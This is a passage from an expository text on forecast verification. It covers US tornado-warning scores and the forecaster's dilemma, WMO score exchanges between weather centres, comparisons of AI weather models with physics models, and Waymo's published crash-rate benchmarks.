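The calculation needs the number of harmless storms that forecasters rightly did not warn about, and there is no natural way to count them. Brooks and Correia assumed that 10% of the storms that forecasters seriously considered produced a tornado. They concede that this figure is arbitrary but think the true one is unlikely to be as low as 5% or as high as 20%.

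They found that $D'$ was about the same before and after 2012, so forecasters had raised their threshold without losing skill. A rough calculation supports this. From 2008 to 2011 the yearly probability of detection averaged 66% and the false alarm ratio was near 75%, which gives a $D'$ of 1.18. From 2012 to 2016 the probability of detection averaged 53%. *Reevaluating Performance in the Statistical Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, by Schoor, Gibbs and Camp, reports an average false alarm ratio of 70% for 2015–2017, and using that figure gives a $D'$ of 1.17. These pairs of rates are close to those at the moderate and strong thresholds in the invented example.

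But small differences in the figures change this result. If the earlier false alarm ratio was 73%, the average that Schoor and colleagues give for 2010–2012, then the earlier $D'$ was 1.26 and forecasters did lose a little skill. Most of the fall in detection would still have come from the change in threshold.

An earlier analysis by Brooks, which Glahn (2005) called "provocative", concluded that the threshold had moved in the other direction during the 1990s, as forecasters became more willing to issue warnings. They detected many more tornadoes, and the false alarm ratio rose only slightly.

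### Was official pressure the cause?

In the spring of 2011, tornadoes devastated parts of the United States, including Joplin, Missouri. Calls for fewer false alarms followed, and Brooks and Correia think forecasters responded to them. Their best evidence is a comparison with severe thunderstorm warnings, which the same service issues. Nobody put similar emphasis on false alarms for thunderstorm warnings, and the performance of those warnings hardly changed in 2012.

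They also ruled out some other explanations. The mix of weak and strong tornadoes was similar before and after, and the differences explain less than a tenth of the fall in detection. Forecasting is harder in years with fewer big outbreaks, but that should also have raised the false alarm ratio, which fell.

The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. Brooks and Correia inferred it from statistics, not from forecasters' own accounts, and they call the change only "consistent with" a response to the criticism. The switch to shorter warnings, which happened at the same time, also reduced detection and lead time.

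Bewley and colleagues later found that detection and lead time were still below target in 2022. Interviewees acknowledged the decline, but the evaluators could not determine its cause and cited Brooks and Correia's explanation.

The yearly goals alone don't explain the change well, because it helped the service meet one goal at the expense of the other two. Criticism after a disaster probably had more influence than they did. False alarms remain a concern, and *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), from the service's parent agency, NOAA, includes a plan to "reduce overwarning".

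The goals could still distort warnings in another way, because they count every tornado equally. From 2008 to 2022 the service recorded about 1,400 tornadoes a year, of which about 1,170 were in the two weakest categories of the six-level damage scale and only 44 were in the three strongest. An office that wanted to meet its goals would therefore concentrate on weak tornadoes. The national average doesn't show that the fall in detection after 2011 was mostly among weak tornadoes, or that the service has met its lead-time goal for the three strongest categories since 2008.

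Some of the service's own staff have criticised these goals. Sherburn, Nagele and Treadway (2024), in *Warning Performance Analytics through the Lens of a Tornado's Lifecycle*, point out that the goals are the same whatever a tornado's intensity. Schoor and colleagues propose a score that gives more credit for notice of stronger tornadoes, up to 25 minutes, and penalises missing them much more heavily. The score leaves out false alarms, so they would publish the false alarm ratio beside it.

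### Who finds the tornadoes

The service scores its warnings against a record it compiles itself, mainly from damage surveys. According to NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for tornadoes*, nobody can watch most tornadoes from beginning to end, so surveyors determine a tornado's path and strength from the damage and estimate its timing from radar. The strength is an inference, because the wind speeds on the damage scale are estimates and not measurements, as the Congressional Research Service's *Tornadoes* explains.

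A tornado that crosses empty land may leave no record. In that case, a warning for it counts as a false alarm, and a failure to warn does not count as a miss.

More searching by surveyors can change the scores even if the warnings stay the same. In the invented example, the moderate threshold gave a probability of detection of 65% and a false alarm ratio of 75%. Suppose surveyors then find ten more tornadoes, each in an area where the warning had been counted as a false alarm. The probability of detection rises to 68% and the false alarm ratio falls to 71%. If the ten tornadoes are instead outside the warned areas, the probability of detection falls to 59% and the false alarm ratio stays at 75%. Surveyors who search harder in warned areas will therefore make the service look better than it is, even if they are honest.

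Bewley and colleagues found large differences between local offices, even between offices with similar numbers of tornadoes, and could not identify the cause. They suggest forecasters' experience, training and staffing as possible reasons. Differences in how thoroughly offices look for damage could be another.

### The forecaster's dilemma

The public usually asks about a forecast after a disaster. In the invented example, a forecaster who warned for all 1,000 storms would have missed none of the 100 tornadoes. Reviewers who examined only the 100 storms that produced tornadoes would find a perfect record and never see the 900 false alarms.

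Lerch and colleagues named this problem in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). If people judge forecasts only when a catastrophe has happened, always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy. The probability of detection and lead time both have this flaw, because they include only tornadoes that occurred. The false alarm ratio is what stops a service from meeting its goals by warning everyone all the time. (After Joplin, unusually, the criticism pushed forecasters the other way.)

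Probability forecasts have the same problem, even under a proper scoring rule. Suppose one forecaster gives a 30% chance of a destructive storm on 100 occasions, and a storm comes on 30 of them. Another forecaster says 100% every time. On the 30 stormy occasions, the well-calibrated forecaster has a Brier score of 0.49 and the alarmist a perfect 0. Over all 100 occasions, the well-calibrated forecaster scores 0.21 and the alarmist 0.70.

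*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting the record by outcome makes extreme events seem underpredicted, even if the forecasts were well calibrated. A reliability diagram avoids this bias because it groups occasions by forecast.

People still have good reason to care most about extreme events. The remedy that Lerch and colleagues discuss is a weighted proper scoring rule, which gives more weight to extreme values but keeps every occasion in the record. For a forecast of wind speed, one such score is

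$$\int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z)-\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the stated probability that the wind will not exceed speed $z$, $y$ is the observed speed, and $\mathbf{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the wind stayed at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. The squared part is the Brier score for a single speed, and the integral adds up these scores over all speeds. The verifier chooses the weights $w(z)$ in advance, for example 1 above 100 kilometres an hour and 0 below. The score covers calm days too, so a forecaster who predicted a hurricane on a calm day still gets a worse score.

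This remedy requires probabilities, but tornado warnings are yes-or-no forecasts. NOAA told the evaluators that it is working on adding probabilities to the software forecasters use to prepare warnings. As long as the warnings themselves stay yes-or-no, the simplest protection is to publish detections and false alarms together and set goals for the pair.

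## Weather centres and AI weather models compared under common rules

The US National Weather Service scores its tornado warnings by its own rules, so it is hard to say whether another service would have done better. Forecasts of the whole atmosphere are easier to compare because several centres make them every day for the same weather. Those centres agreed on common scoring rules, and meteorologists now apply similar rules to AI weather models. The AI models are often more accurate, but the ranking can depend heavily on which rules are used.

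### The exchange of scores

Several national weather services run computer models of the global atmosphere, as does the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which belongs to a group of European states. These centres exchange forecast scores every month under World Meteorological Organization (WMO) rules.

In 2011 WMO's congress approved a revision of the existing rules for exchanging forecast scores. ECMWF (2011) listed the main changes: a finer grid (1.5 degrees instead of 2.5), a fixed method of converting forecasts to that grid, and a common record of the normal climate. The congress also made ECMWF the lead centre, which collects and publishes the scores.

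Such details can change a score. According to WMO (2012), ECMWF and the Canadian and Japanese centres tested the effects of grid, smoothing, interpolation and climate record. WMO's *Standardized Verification of Deterministic NWP Products* (2012) leaves little of this to the individual centre:

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Forecasts | Those that start at midnight and noon UTC, scored separately at every 12 hours ahead |
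| Quantities | Sea-level pressure, plus temperature, wind, humidity and pressure patterns at fixed levels up to about 10 km |
| Grid | 1.5 degrees of latitude and longitude, about 167 km at the equator |
| Observations | The centre's own analysis, and a common list of weather-balloon stations |
| Normal climate | One daily record for all centres |
| Delivery | As soon as possible after the end of each month |

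An analysis is a centre's best estimate of the state of the atmosphere at one moment, which it makes by combining observations with a short forecast. It covers the whole globe, including oceans where nobody launches balloons. The main score is the root mean square error:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i-a_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i}},\qquad w_i=\cos\phi_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the forecast at grid point $i$, $a_i$ is the analysis and $\phi_i$ is the latitude. Grid points are closer together towards the poles, so without the weights the Arctic would count far too much. With them, a point at 60 degrees north counts half as much as one on the equator. The rules also require centres to average monthly errors by taking the square root of the mean of their squares, so errors of 10 metres in one month and 20 in the next give 15.8 metres, not 15.

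When a centre scores its forecasts against its own analysis, the score depends partly on how it produces that analysis, and in the tropics this affects the ranking. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, explain that a centre with smoother analyses and forecasts can get a lower error there. ECMWF does not lead in two-day forecasts of tropical winds about 1.5 km up when every centre uses its own analysis, but it has the smallest overall error for tropical winds when forecasts are compared with weather balloon measurements.

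The balloon scores have a smaller weakness, because the rules advise each centre to leave out measurements that its own analysis rejected as faulty. A centre's system tends to reject measurements far from what it predicted, so some of those left out may be correct readings that the model failed to predict.

According to ECMWF's *WMO Lead Centre for Deterministic Forecast Verification (WMO-LCDNV)*, the exchange is meant to give forecasters consistent information about the models they use and to help the centres compare and improve their forecasts. The exchange was probably easier to accept because the centres already depended on each other. No country can observe the whole atmosphere, so they relied on each other's measurements, and many national services use forecasts from several centres. They also had less to lose than companies would, because most are public bodies whose income doesn't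 depend on selling forecasts to each other's customers.

The arrangement still involves a good deal of trust, because each centre calculates its own scores and ECMWF, the lead centre, is also a competitor. The safeguards are mostly annual reports in which every centre must state how it applied the rules and what it changed in its model. For ocean waves, ECMWF collects the other centres' forecasts and scores them against buoys, which stops those centres from scoring themselves but gives one competitor more control.

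The 2012 rules also cover only the atmosphere above the surface, plus sea-level pressure, so a forecaster can learn little from the resulting scores about how well a model predicts tomorrow's temperature in a particular town. In October 2014, a WMO meeting agreed a draft standard for surface weather. A separate standard for seasonal forecasts requires reliability diagrams that show the number of forecasts at each probability.

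### The European Centre's yearly evaluation

ECMWF publishes a yearly evaluation of its own forecasts. ECMWF and its member states agreed on the headline scores, and the evaluation repeats the same plots each year so that readers can compare editions. A centre that chose new plots every year could pick ones that made its forecasts look good.

One headline score is the number of days ahead at which forecasts of the large-scale pressure pattern stop being good enough. Each day, ECMWF calculates how far the forecast and the analysis each depart from the normal climate at every grid point, then correlates the two sets of departures. A forecast is good enough if this correlation is at least 80%. In the September 2025 edition, Haiden and colleagues report that the score has stayed high but shows no clear sign of improvement.

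Weather centres such as ECMWF and the US National Hurricane Center use a reference forecast to separate better forecasting from easier weather. ECMWF's reference comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that uses one fixed version of its model. Because that version never improves, changes in its error reflect the weather. ECMWF's rain forecasts became less skilful from 2022, but so did the reference forecasts, so the weather was probably responsible. The average three-day error in the position of tropical cyclones fell to its lowest value, slightly below 150 km, but had barely changed relative to the reference in recent years, which suggests that easier weather contributed to the record.

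Haiden and colleagues state on the first page of the evaluation that other centres have partly taken the lead in forecasting surface weather, especially at short range. The German weather service had the best ensemble forecasts of temperature near the ground for the first few days, with ECMWF second. An ensemble is a set of forecasts from slightly different starting conditions, which together give probabilities. ECMWF's ensemble rain forecasts were weaker than some competitors' up to about day five. Haiden and colleagues also report that a model upgrade in November 2024 made some ensemble members too extreme, and that ECMWF predicted about twice the normal storm activity for the 2024 Atlantic hurricane season, when actual activity was about 20% above normal.

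ECMWF presents the evaluation to a committee of its member states, which pay for the forecasts and can act on these admissions. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, the committee noted that ECMWF does not generally lead for surface weather, but welcomed a 10% cut in errors for ensemble forecasts of temperature and wind near the ground.

### AI models enter the comparison

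Traditional weather models solve the physical equations that govern the atmosphere. AI weather models instead use decades of past weather data, usually the ERA5 dataset, to learn how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another. Once trained, they can produce a forecast in minutes.

In 2023 ECMWF began running AI models itself, including Google DeepMind's GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather. It started them from the same analysis as its physics model, so different starting conditions could not explain a bad result. The developers had released models that others could run, so they did not have to score their own forecasts or send anyone their results.

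ECMWF has also built its own AI model, AIFS. The single-forecast version became operational in February 2025 and the ensemble in July. In the September evaluation, the best AI models forecast the upper atmosphere as accurately as ECMWF's physics model did at a range about eight hours shorter. The physics model's lead over the other centres' models was about as large. By spring 2026, ECMWF reported that AIFS's errors were 5–15% smaller than the physics model's for most variables.

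The AI models' lead tends to shrink over time unless developers retrain them on recent analyses. AIFS predicts the positions of tropical cyclones much better than the physics model does, but it underestimates their strength.

ECMWF (2026) reports that AIFS, despite good average scores and a very good start, began to produce blobs of rain, which staff called "rain pox", far from any real weather system. An upgrade to the physics model had changed the soil moisture in the starting conditions, and AIFS had learned a false relationship in which wet soil led to rain. ECMWF corrected the soil data and retrained AIFS to give soil moisture less weight. Tests on past weather could easily have missed the fault, because it appeared only when the inputs changed.

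Researchers outside the centres mostly use WeatherBench, a public benchmark that supplies reference data on a common grid and an archive of forecasts. People with no training in meteorology can use it to test a new model. *Extreme Weather Bench* (McGovern, Mandelbaum and colleagues, 2026) says that WeatherBench is quickly becoming the standard for large-scale evaluation, but that it has no case studies and does not cover the range of dangerous weather.

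### The 2025 hurricane season

The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its forecasting in 2025, and it scored Google DeepMind's model in the same tables as the others. The table shows errors in 48-hour forecasts for the Atlantic, with skill calculated against the Center's usual reference forecasts. The comparison is homogeneous, meaning that every model is scored on the same cases, with 135 forecasts for track and 137 for intensity.

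| Forecast | Track error (nautical miles) | Track skill | Intensity error (knots) | Intensity skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 49.2 | 74% | 13.1 | 43% |
| Google DeepMind | 41.4 | 78% | 12.3 | 46% |
| ECMWF physics model | 65.2 | 66% | 24.3 | −6% |
| US global physics model | 78.9 | 59% | 20.2 | 12% |
| Reference | 191.0 | 0% | 22.9 | 0% |

Cangialosi and colleagues call DeepMind's lead over the official track forecasts slight. The lead is slight in terms of skill, but DeepMind's track error was 16% lower at 48 hours and 18% lower at 72. At 120 hours the official forecast was slightly better, with an error of 168.5 nautical miles against DeepMind's 173.1. In the eastern North Pacific, by contrast, DeepMind's track error was only 6% below the official one at 48 hours but 22% below it at 120.

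A single ranking would hide the difference between how well ECMWF's model forecast track and how well it forecast intensity. Its track forecasts ranked in the middle up to 72 hours ahead and among the best at four and five days, but its intensity forecasts at 48 hours were worse than those from a simple formula based on past storms. In the eastern North Pacific, its intensity forecasts had no skill at any range. Someone who chose a model by its track forecasts alone might therefore rely on it for wind speeds that it predicts badly.

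The comparison with DeepMind's model is not quite even, however, because DeepMind's entry is the average of an ensemble, while ECMWF's is a single forecast, and averaging tends to reduce error. The average of the US model's ensemble had a 48-hour track error of 68.4 nautical miles, 13% less than the single US forecast. DeepMind's error was 36% below that of ECMWF's single forecast, so averaging probably explains some of the gap but not most of it.

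One season is also a small sample. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms. The 135 forecasts were made at six-hour intervals for about 11 later storms, so many nearly repeat one another. The result in a second ocean basin makes luck a less likely explanation. The Center's report on the 2025 season is dated 30 March 2026, after the Center had finished reconstructing the storms. The 2026 Atlantic season ended on 30 November, and on the same schedule, comparable scores for 2026 would appear in spring 2027.

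### Training on the score

Verifiers used to apply scores only after a forecast was made, but developers now often train AI weather models to minimise those same scores. WMO's *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence Weather Prediction* (2025) warns that the choice of score can therefore shape how a model behaves. Training on some scores produces forecasts that are too smooth, while training on others produces forecasts with too much rain.

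An invented example shows how smoothing comes about. Suppose that on certain summer days there is a 20% chance that the temperature will reach 42°C and an 80% chance that it will reach 37°C, and that the existing record is 40°C. Nobody can tell in advance which days will be the hot ones. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average, 38°C:

$$0.2\times(42-38)^2+0.8\times(37-38)^2=4$$

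A model that forecasts 38°C on all these days has the best possible score, but it never forecasts a record or any temperature that actually occurs. A second model might forecast 42°C on a fifth of the days, picked at random, and 37°C on the rest. It would forecast records as often as they happen, but it would be wrong by five degrees on 32% of the days, so its average squared error would be 8, twice that of the first model.

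If a storm could end up in any of several places, the average of those possibilities on a map is a wide, weak storm. This smoothing is probably one reason AIFS forecasts tropical cyclones that are too weak.

Training on squared error has much the same effect as the hedging Brier complained of, but without the intention to deceive. The average of the possible outcomes is also a legitimate forecast, as long as users know they are getting an average. A traditional physics model instead gives one possible course of the weather, so scoring by squared error puts it at a disadvantage.

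The conflict is much milder when the forecast is a probability. A model trained on a proper scoring rule scores best by learning the true probabilities, which is also what users want. Google's WeatherNext 2, an ensemble trained this way, forecast record heat in 2022 about as often as it occurred.

AI models can gain a second advantage when they are verified against the dataset they were trained on. A model trained on ERA5 also learns ERA5's errors. If the verifier then scores its forecasts against ERA5, the model gets credit for reproducing those errors, even if the test year was not in its training data.

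### The dispute over record-breaking weather

AI models learn from past weather, so many meteorologists expected them to do badly in weather more extreme than any on record. In 2026 a global study by Zhang and colleagues seemed to confirm this. They found that AI models underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records were broken, and by how much, while ECMWF's physics model did better. Several later papers reached different conclusions.

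In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics model with three AI models, scoring the same forecasts in several ways. They used 708 start times in 2022 and counted a value as a record if it was more extreme than any in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for that place and month. The next table converts their results for heat over land, pooled over forecasts one to ten days ahead, into figures per 100 records that occurred. The last column is Gilbert's first ratio, which he proposed for Finley's tornado forecasts.

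| Model | Records forecast | Correct | False alarms | Missed | Gilbert's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics model | 152 | 53 | 99 | 47 | 0.27 |
| GraphCast | 60 | 30 | 30 | 70 | 0.23 |
| Aurora (Microsoft) | 38 | 27 | 11 | 73 | 0.24 |
| Pangu-Weather | 37 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 0.16 |

The physics model correctly forecast twice as many records as Aurora but raised nine times as many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues had measured errors only for weather that broke a record. The physics model generally has smaller errors when measured this way, but the method is subject to the forecaster's dilemma because it ignores false alarms.

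Biegert and colleagues also used a weighted squared error that covers every occasion but counts only the part of the error beyond the record. By this score, the physics model did considerably worse than all three AI models at longer ranges. But the score is not neutral either. For a record $t$, a forecast $x$ and an observation $y$, it is

$$(y-t)_+^2-(x-t)_+^2-2(y-x)(x-t)_+$$

where $(z)_+$ means $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the record is 40°C. If the forecast is 39°C and the temperature reaches 41°C, the penalty for the miss is 1. If the forecast is 41°C and the temperature reaches only 39°C, the penalty for the false alarm is −1 + 4, or 3. A town that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than be caught out by record heat should weigh the two errors the other way round.

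Splitting the weighted score into calibration and a measure of information much like Murphy's resolution gives the most useful result. The models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about coming record-breaking weather, although Pangu-Weather's contained the least. The models differed mainly in calibration, meaning how readily they forecast an extreme. Much of the apparent difference in ability therefore came from different thresholds, as it did with tornado warnings after 2011.

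Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue against comparing an average with a single possible outcome, so they compared ensembles. For heat records over land in 2022, forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than that of ECMWF's physics ensemble, and an older Google model's was 21% better. Depending on the forecast range, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2.

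Weather services usually correct a physics model's raw output before they issue a forecast, so Wessel and colleagues also tested a corrected version. Correction reduced the share of records that were more extreme than every ensemble member's forecast to 9–16%, as low as for the AI models. But the corrected version's Brier score for records was only 14% better than the raw ensemble's. The AI models therefore still outperform what a service would publish, but by less than they outperform the raw output.

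### How the reference data change the ranking

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, also compared ensembles for 2022, but checked them against two estimates of the actual weather, ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analysis. Against ERA5, all four AI ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records at every forecast range. Two days ahead, they were 18–34% better for heat and 34–41% better for cold, on a proper score that covers every occasion but counts only errors beyond the record. For wind records, three of the AI ensembles were 16–19% better and the fourth, a small version of a Google model, was 29% worse.

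The ranking changed when the forecasts were scored against the operational analysis instead of ERA5. For all temperatures two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles had errors 43–61% larger than the physics ensemble's, although they had beaten it when scored against ERA5. WeatherNext 2's error was 31% smaller than the physics ensemble's. The other three had been trained on ERA5 and started their forecasts from it, while Google had adjusted WeatherNext 2 to the operational analysis. This strongly suggests that part of each model's score measures how closely it matches a particular dataset.

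Even the number of records depends on the dataset. Over land in 2022, ERA5 contains 5,129 cases of record heat and 2,971 of record wind, while the operational analysis contains 3,514 of record heat and 5,838 of record wind. A case is one grid square at one time, so a single heatwave produces many. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared both datasets with earlier records from ERA5, so some cases in the operational analysis may reflect a difference between the datasets rather than unusual weather.

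When they counted only heat that beat the old record by at least twice its normal year-to-year variation, the AI models' advantage two days ahead grew to 55–62%. But this left only 28 cases, and much of the gain came from days when no such record was set. The physics ensemble had forecast these extreme records about eight times too often. Wessel and colleagues, however, found that heat records happened about one and a half times as often as the same ensemble predicted. The two studies used different margins, grids and observations, any of which could explain the disagreement.

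The evidence on heat now favours AI ensembles. WeatherNext 2 did well in both studies and against both datasets, and Wessel and colleagues confirmed their results with measurements from weather stations. But both studies cover only 2022, so they are not independent tests on different weather. The evidence on wind is mixed. Van Velthoven and colleagues also rescored single forecasts for 2020 and found that the physics model still had smaller wind errors when records were broken, whichever dataset they used. The ranking for single temperature forecasts depended on the dataset.

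### New tests for AI models

More than 200 specialists discussed these problems at a workshop in October 2025, organised by WMO's verification group and a related group on weather modelling. They then planned a joint project to score AI and physics models on a shared global dataset. It will check whether forecasts are physically consistent as well as accurate, give more attention to Africa, South Asia, South America and the polar regions, and try to keep training data out of the tests.

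In *Verification of AI–based environmental forecasting systems*, Bröcker, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) point out that most evaluations cover a few years at most, which is short compared with the slower variations in the atmosphere. They want benchmarks to include real measurements as well as analyses, along with standard plots and code that experts have checked for fairness. They also warn against designing new verification methods to suit AI models. They say meteorologists should be able to interpret the results, so that they can use the methods to hold the models to account.

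Extreme Weather Bench is an attempt to build such a benchmark. McGovern and colleagues collected cases from 2020 to 2024 in five categories: heatwaves, severe freezes, outbreaks of severe storms, tropical cyclones and atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air that can bring heavy rain). They use storm reports, cyclone tracks and weather station measurements where possible, and ERA5 otherwise.

The comparison uses scores chosen to reflect harm to people. For a heatwave, one score is the error in the day's lowest temperature, because more people die if the nights stay hot. An overall average could hide such an error. Squared error also counts a storm forecast at the wrong time as two errors, one for the storm the model forecast and one for the storm it missed, so a model that forecast no storm would get a better score.

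To limit the forecaster's dilemma, McGovern and colleagues added marginal events for heatwaves, freezes and severe storms, but not for the other two categories. The first version also scores only single forecasts, although the dispute over records suggests that probabilities give a fairer comparison. No complete public archive of dangerous weather exists outside the United States, so the choice of cases elsewhere depends partly on which events were reported in the news or the scientific literature.

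The test cases are also public, and some recent AI models were trained on data from those years. McGovern and colleagues ask developers to leave all five years out of training, but a developer could ignore the request and get a better score. The monthly exchange between weather centres is much harder to cheat this way, because developers can't train a model on weather that hasn't happened yet.

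## Waymo's published crash rates

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published comparisons of its crash rate with that of human drivers since September 2024, usually updating them every few months. In its latest analysis, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Outside researchers have also found a large advantage for Waymo. But the comparison excludes freeways, and in November 2026 California barred Waymo from them for behaviour that a crash rate does not measure.

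### How Waymo calculates the rates

Waymo calculates its crash rates from the crash reports it must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. It counts crashes in which anyone reported an injury, crashes in which an airbag went off, and crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault and injuries to people outside the Waymo car. Waymo divides each count by the miles its cars drove without a human driver.

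The human benchmark serves as the reference forecast. It comes from police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates, and covers only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets. Waymo then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police.

Both rates count crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that travels 100 miles and then hits another car has the same crash rate as each of those drivers. If Waymo counted crashes instead of crashed vehicles for human drivers, its car would look twice as dangerous as the human-driven ones.

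### "82% fewer" as a skill score

Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. The reduction has the same form as a skill score, with the crash rate in place of the forecast error and zero as the perfect score:

$$\frac{3.77-0.67}{3.77}=0.82$$

The comparison doesn't include a prediction of Waymo's crash rate, so it measures performance against a reference but not calibration.

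| Area | Million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| **All** | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The human rates vary much more than Waymo's. San Francisco accounts for 30% of the miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected of human drivers, so the overall result depends heavily on that city's benchmark. Without San Francisco, the reduction would be 73%.

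Waymo publishes 95% confidence intervals for its results. Its cars were in about 182 injury crashes, enough that chance would typically move the 82% reduction by no more than about three percentage points either way. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is much less certain, because it comes from about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it hasn't yet driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison.

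The injury figure was also 82% in Waymo's report on 170 million miles and in its report on 220 million (Waymo, 2026). A steady figure can hide a recent change, because each update includes all the earlier miles. If the injury crash rate had doubled over the latest 50 million miles, the overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Waymo keeps its old data files online, so readers can check for such a change by subtracting an earlier release from a later one.

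### Is the human benchmark fair?

Both of Waymo's adjustments raise the estimated human crash rate, which makes its cars look safer by comparison. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.57, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would fall to 74%. According to Waymo's release notes (2025), the location adjustment raised the injury benchmark by 29% when it was introduced in October 2024. If it still raises the benchmark by that much, removing both adjustments would leave a reduction of about 66%.

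Both adjustments are reasonable. Taxis spend more time in dense areas, where people crash more often, and many human crashes go unreported. But the 32% is a national estimate, and Waymo concedes that it may not fit the cities where its cars drive. The confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty, which could be larger than the uncertainty from chance. The airbag comparison is a useful check because it doesn't correct for unreported crashes, and it also shows an 82% reduction.

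Waymo's standard benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used detailed traffic data to add this adjustment in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, a study of 127 million miles. Human crash rates were highest between midnight and 4 a.m., and Waymo drove a larger share of its miles at risky times than human drivers did. With the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes was again 82%.

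Another objection is that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on road safety as it is now, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that it did with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall, and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. Old cars therefore explain little of the difference, but the study doesn't show how Waymo compares with a careful driver.

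Professional drivers would be another natural reference. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the human drivers, while its competitor Cruise had a much higher one. But the comparison covered only about a million miles for Waymo and about three quarters of a million for Cruise. Waymo says no public data would support such a comparison across many places and kinds of crash.

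Driverless cars are also often empty, which gives them an advantage unrelated to how well they drive. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of driverless crashes from several companies happened with no passenger on board. Someone was hurt in 28% of the more serious driverless crashes, compared with 66% of similar crashes with human drivers. Among driverless cars with passengers, the figure rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo's best reply is again the airbag comparison, because its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

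### Outside checks

Waymo's researchers published the benchmark and the method in peer-reviewed journal articles in 2024 and 2025. Peer review is a check on the method, but the company was still assessing its own cars.

A more independent check is IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that US insurers fund. Its researchers worked through crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the resulting rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. The skill score is therefore

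$$\frac{4.06-1.28}{4.06}=0.68$$

or 68%. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

The 68% reduction depends on the researchers' judgement about which crashes people would report. They kept 22% of the 736 crashes they considered. Jang had a language model apply a similar written rule to a comparable set of crashes, and it classed 27% as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's crash count rose in the same proportion, the reduction would be about 61%.

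IIHS also found large differences between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 71% below it in Los Angeles, but only 35% below it in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above the human rate, though the sample was small. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is 90% below the human rate, but it covers only injury crashes and a longer period. Waymo also says that California police records miss many crashes that cause only property damage, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. That may explain part of the San Francisco result, but it would also apply to Los Angeles.

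Waymo gave this problem as its reason for removing police-reported crashes from its main charts in June 2025. The measure had been less favorable to Waymo than the others; in the company's study of its first 7.1 million miles, police-reported crashes were 55% below the human rate and injury crashes were 80% below it. The reason is plausible, and Waymo kept the results in its downloads. But it made the change after seeing the results, whereas ECMWF agrees its headline scores with its member states.

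The IIHS study isn't fully independent of Waymo either. It used the company's mileage figures, and its lead author, Eric Teoh, had helped Waymo's researchers write a checklist of good practice for such studies.

### What the law requires

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies that operate automated driving systems to report their crashes. At first they had to report any property damage. IIHS gives the example of a car that scrapes its underside while turning into a parking lot.

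An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 relaxed the reporting rule for crashes without injuries. A company must now report such a crash if the damage is more than $1,000. If there is less damage, it must report the crash only if no other vehicle was involved or its own car struck something. For example, Waymo has to report a light bump if its car hits another car, but not if the other car hits it. No crash records for human drivers follow this pattern, so Waymo stopped comparing its total crash rate with a human benchmark. The injury and airbag comparisons were unaffected, because companies must still report all of those crashes.

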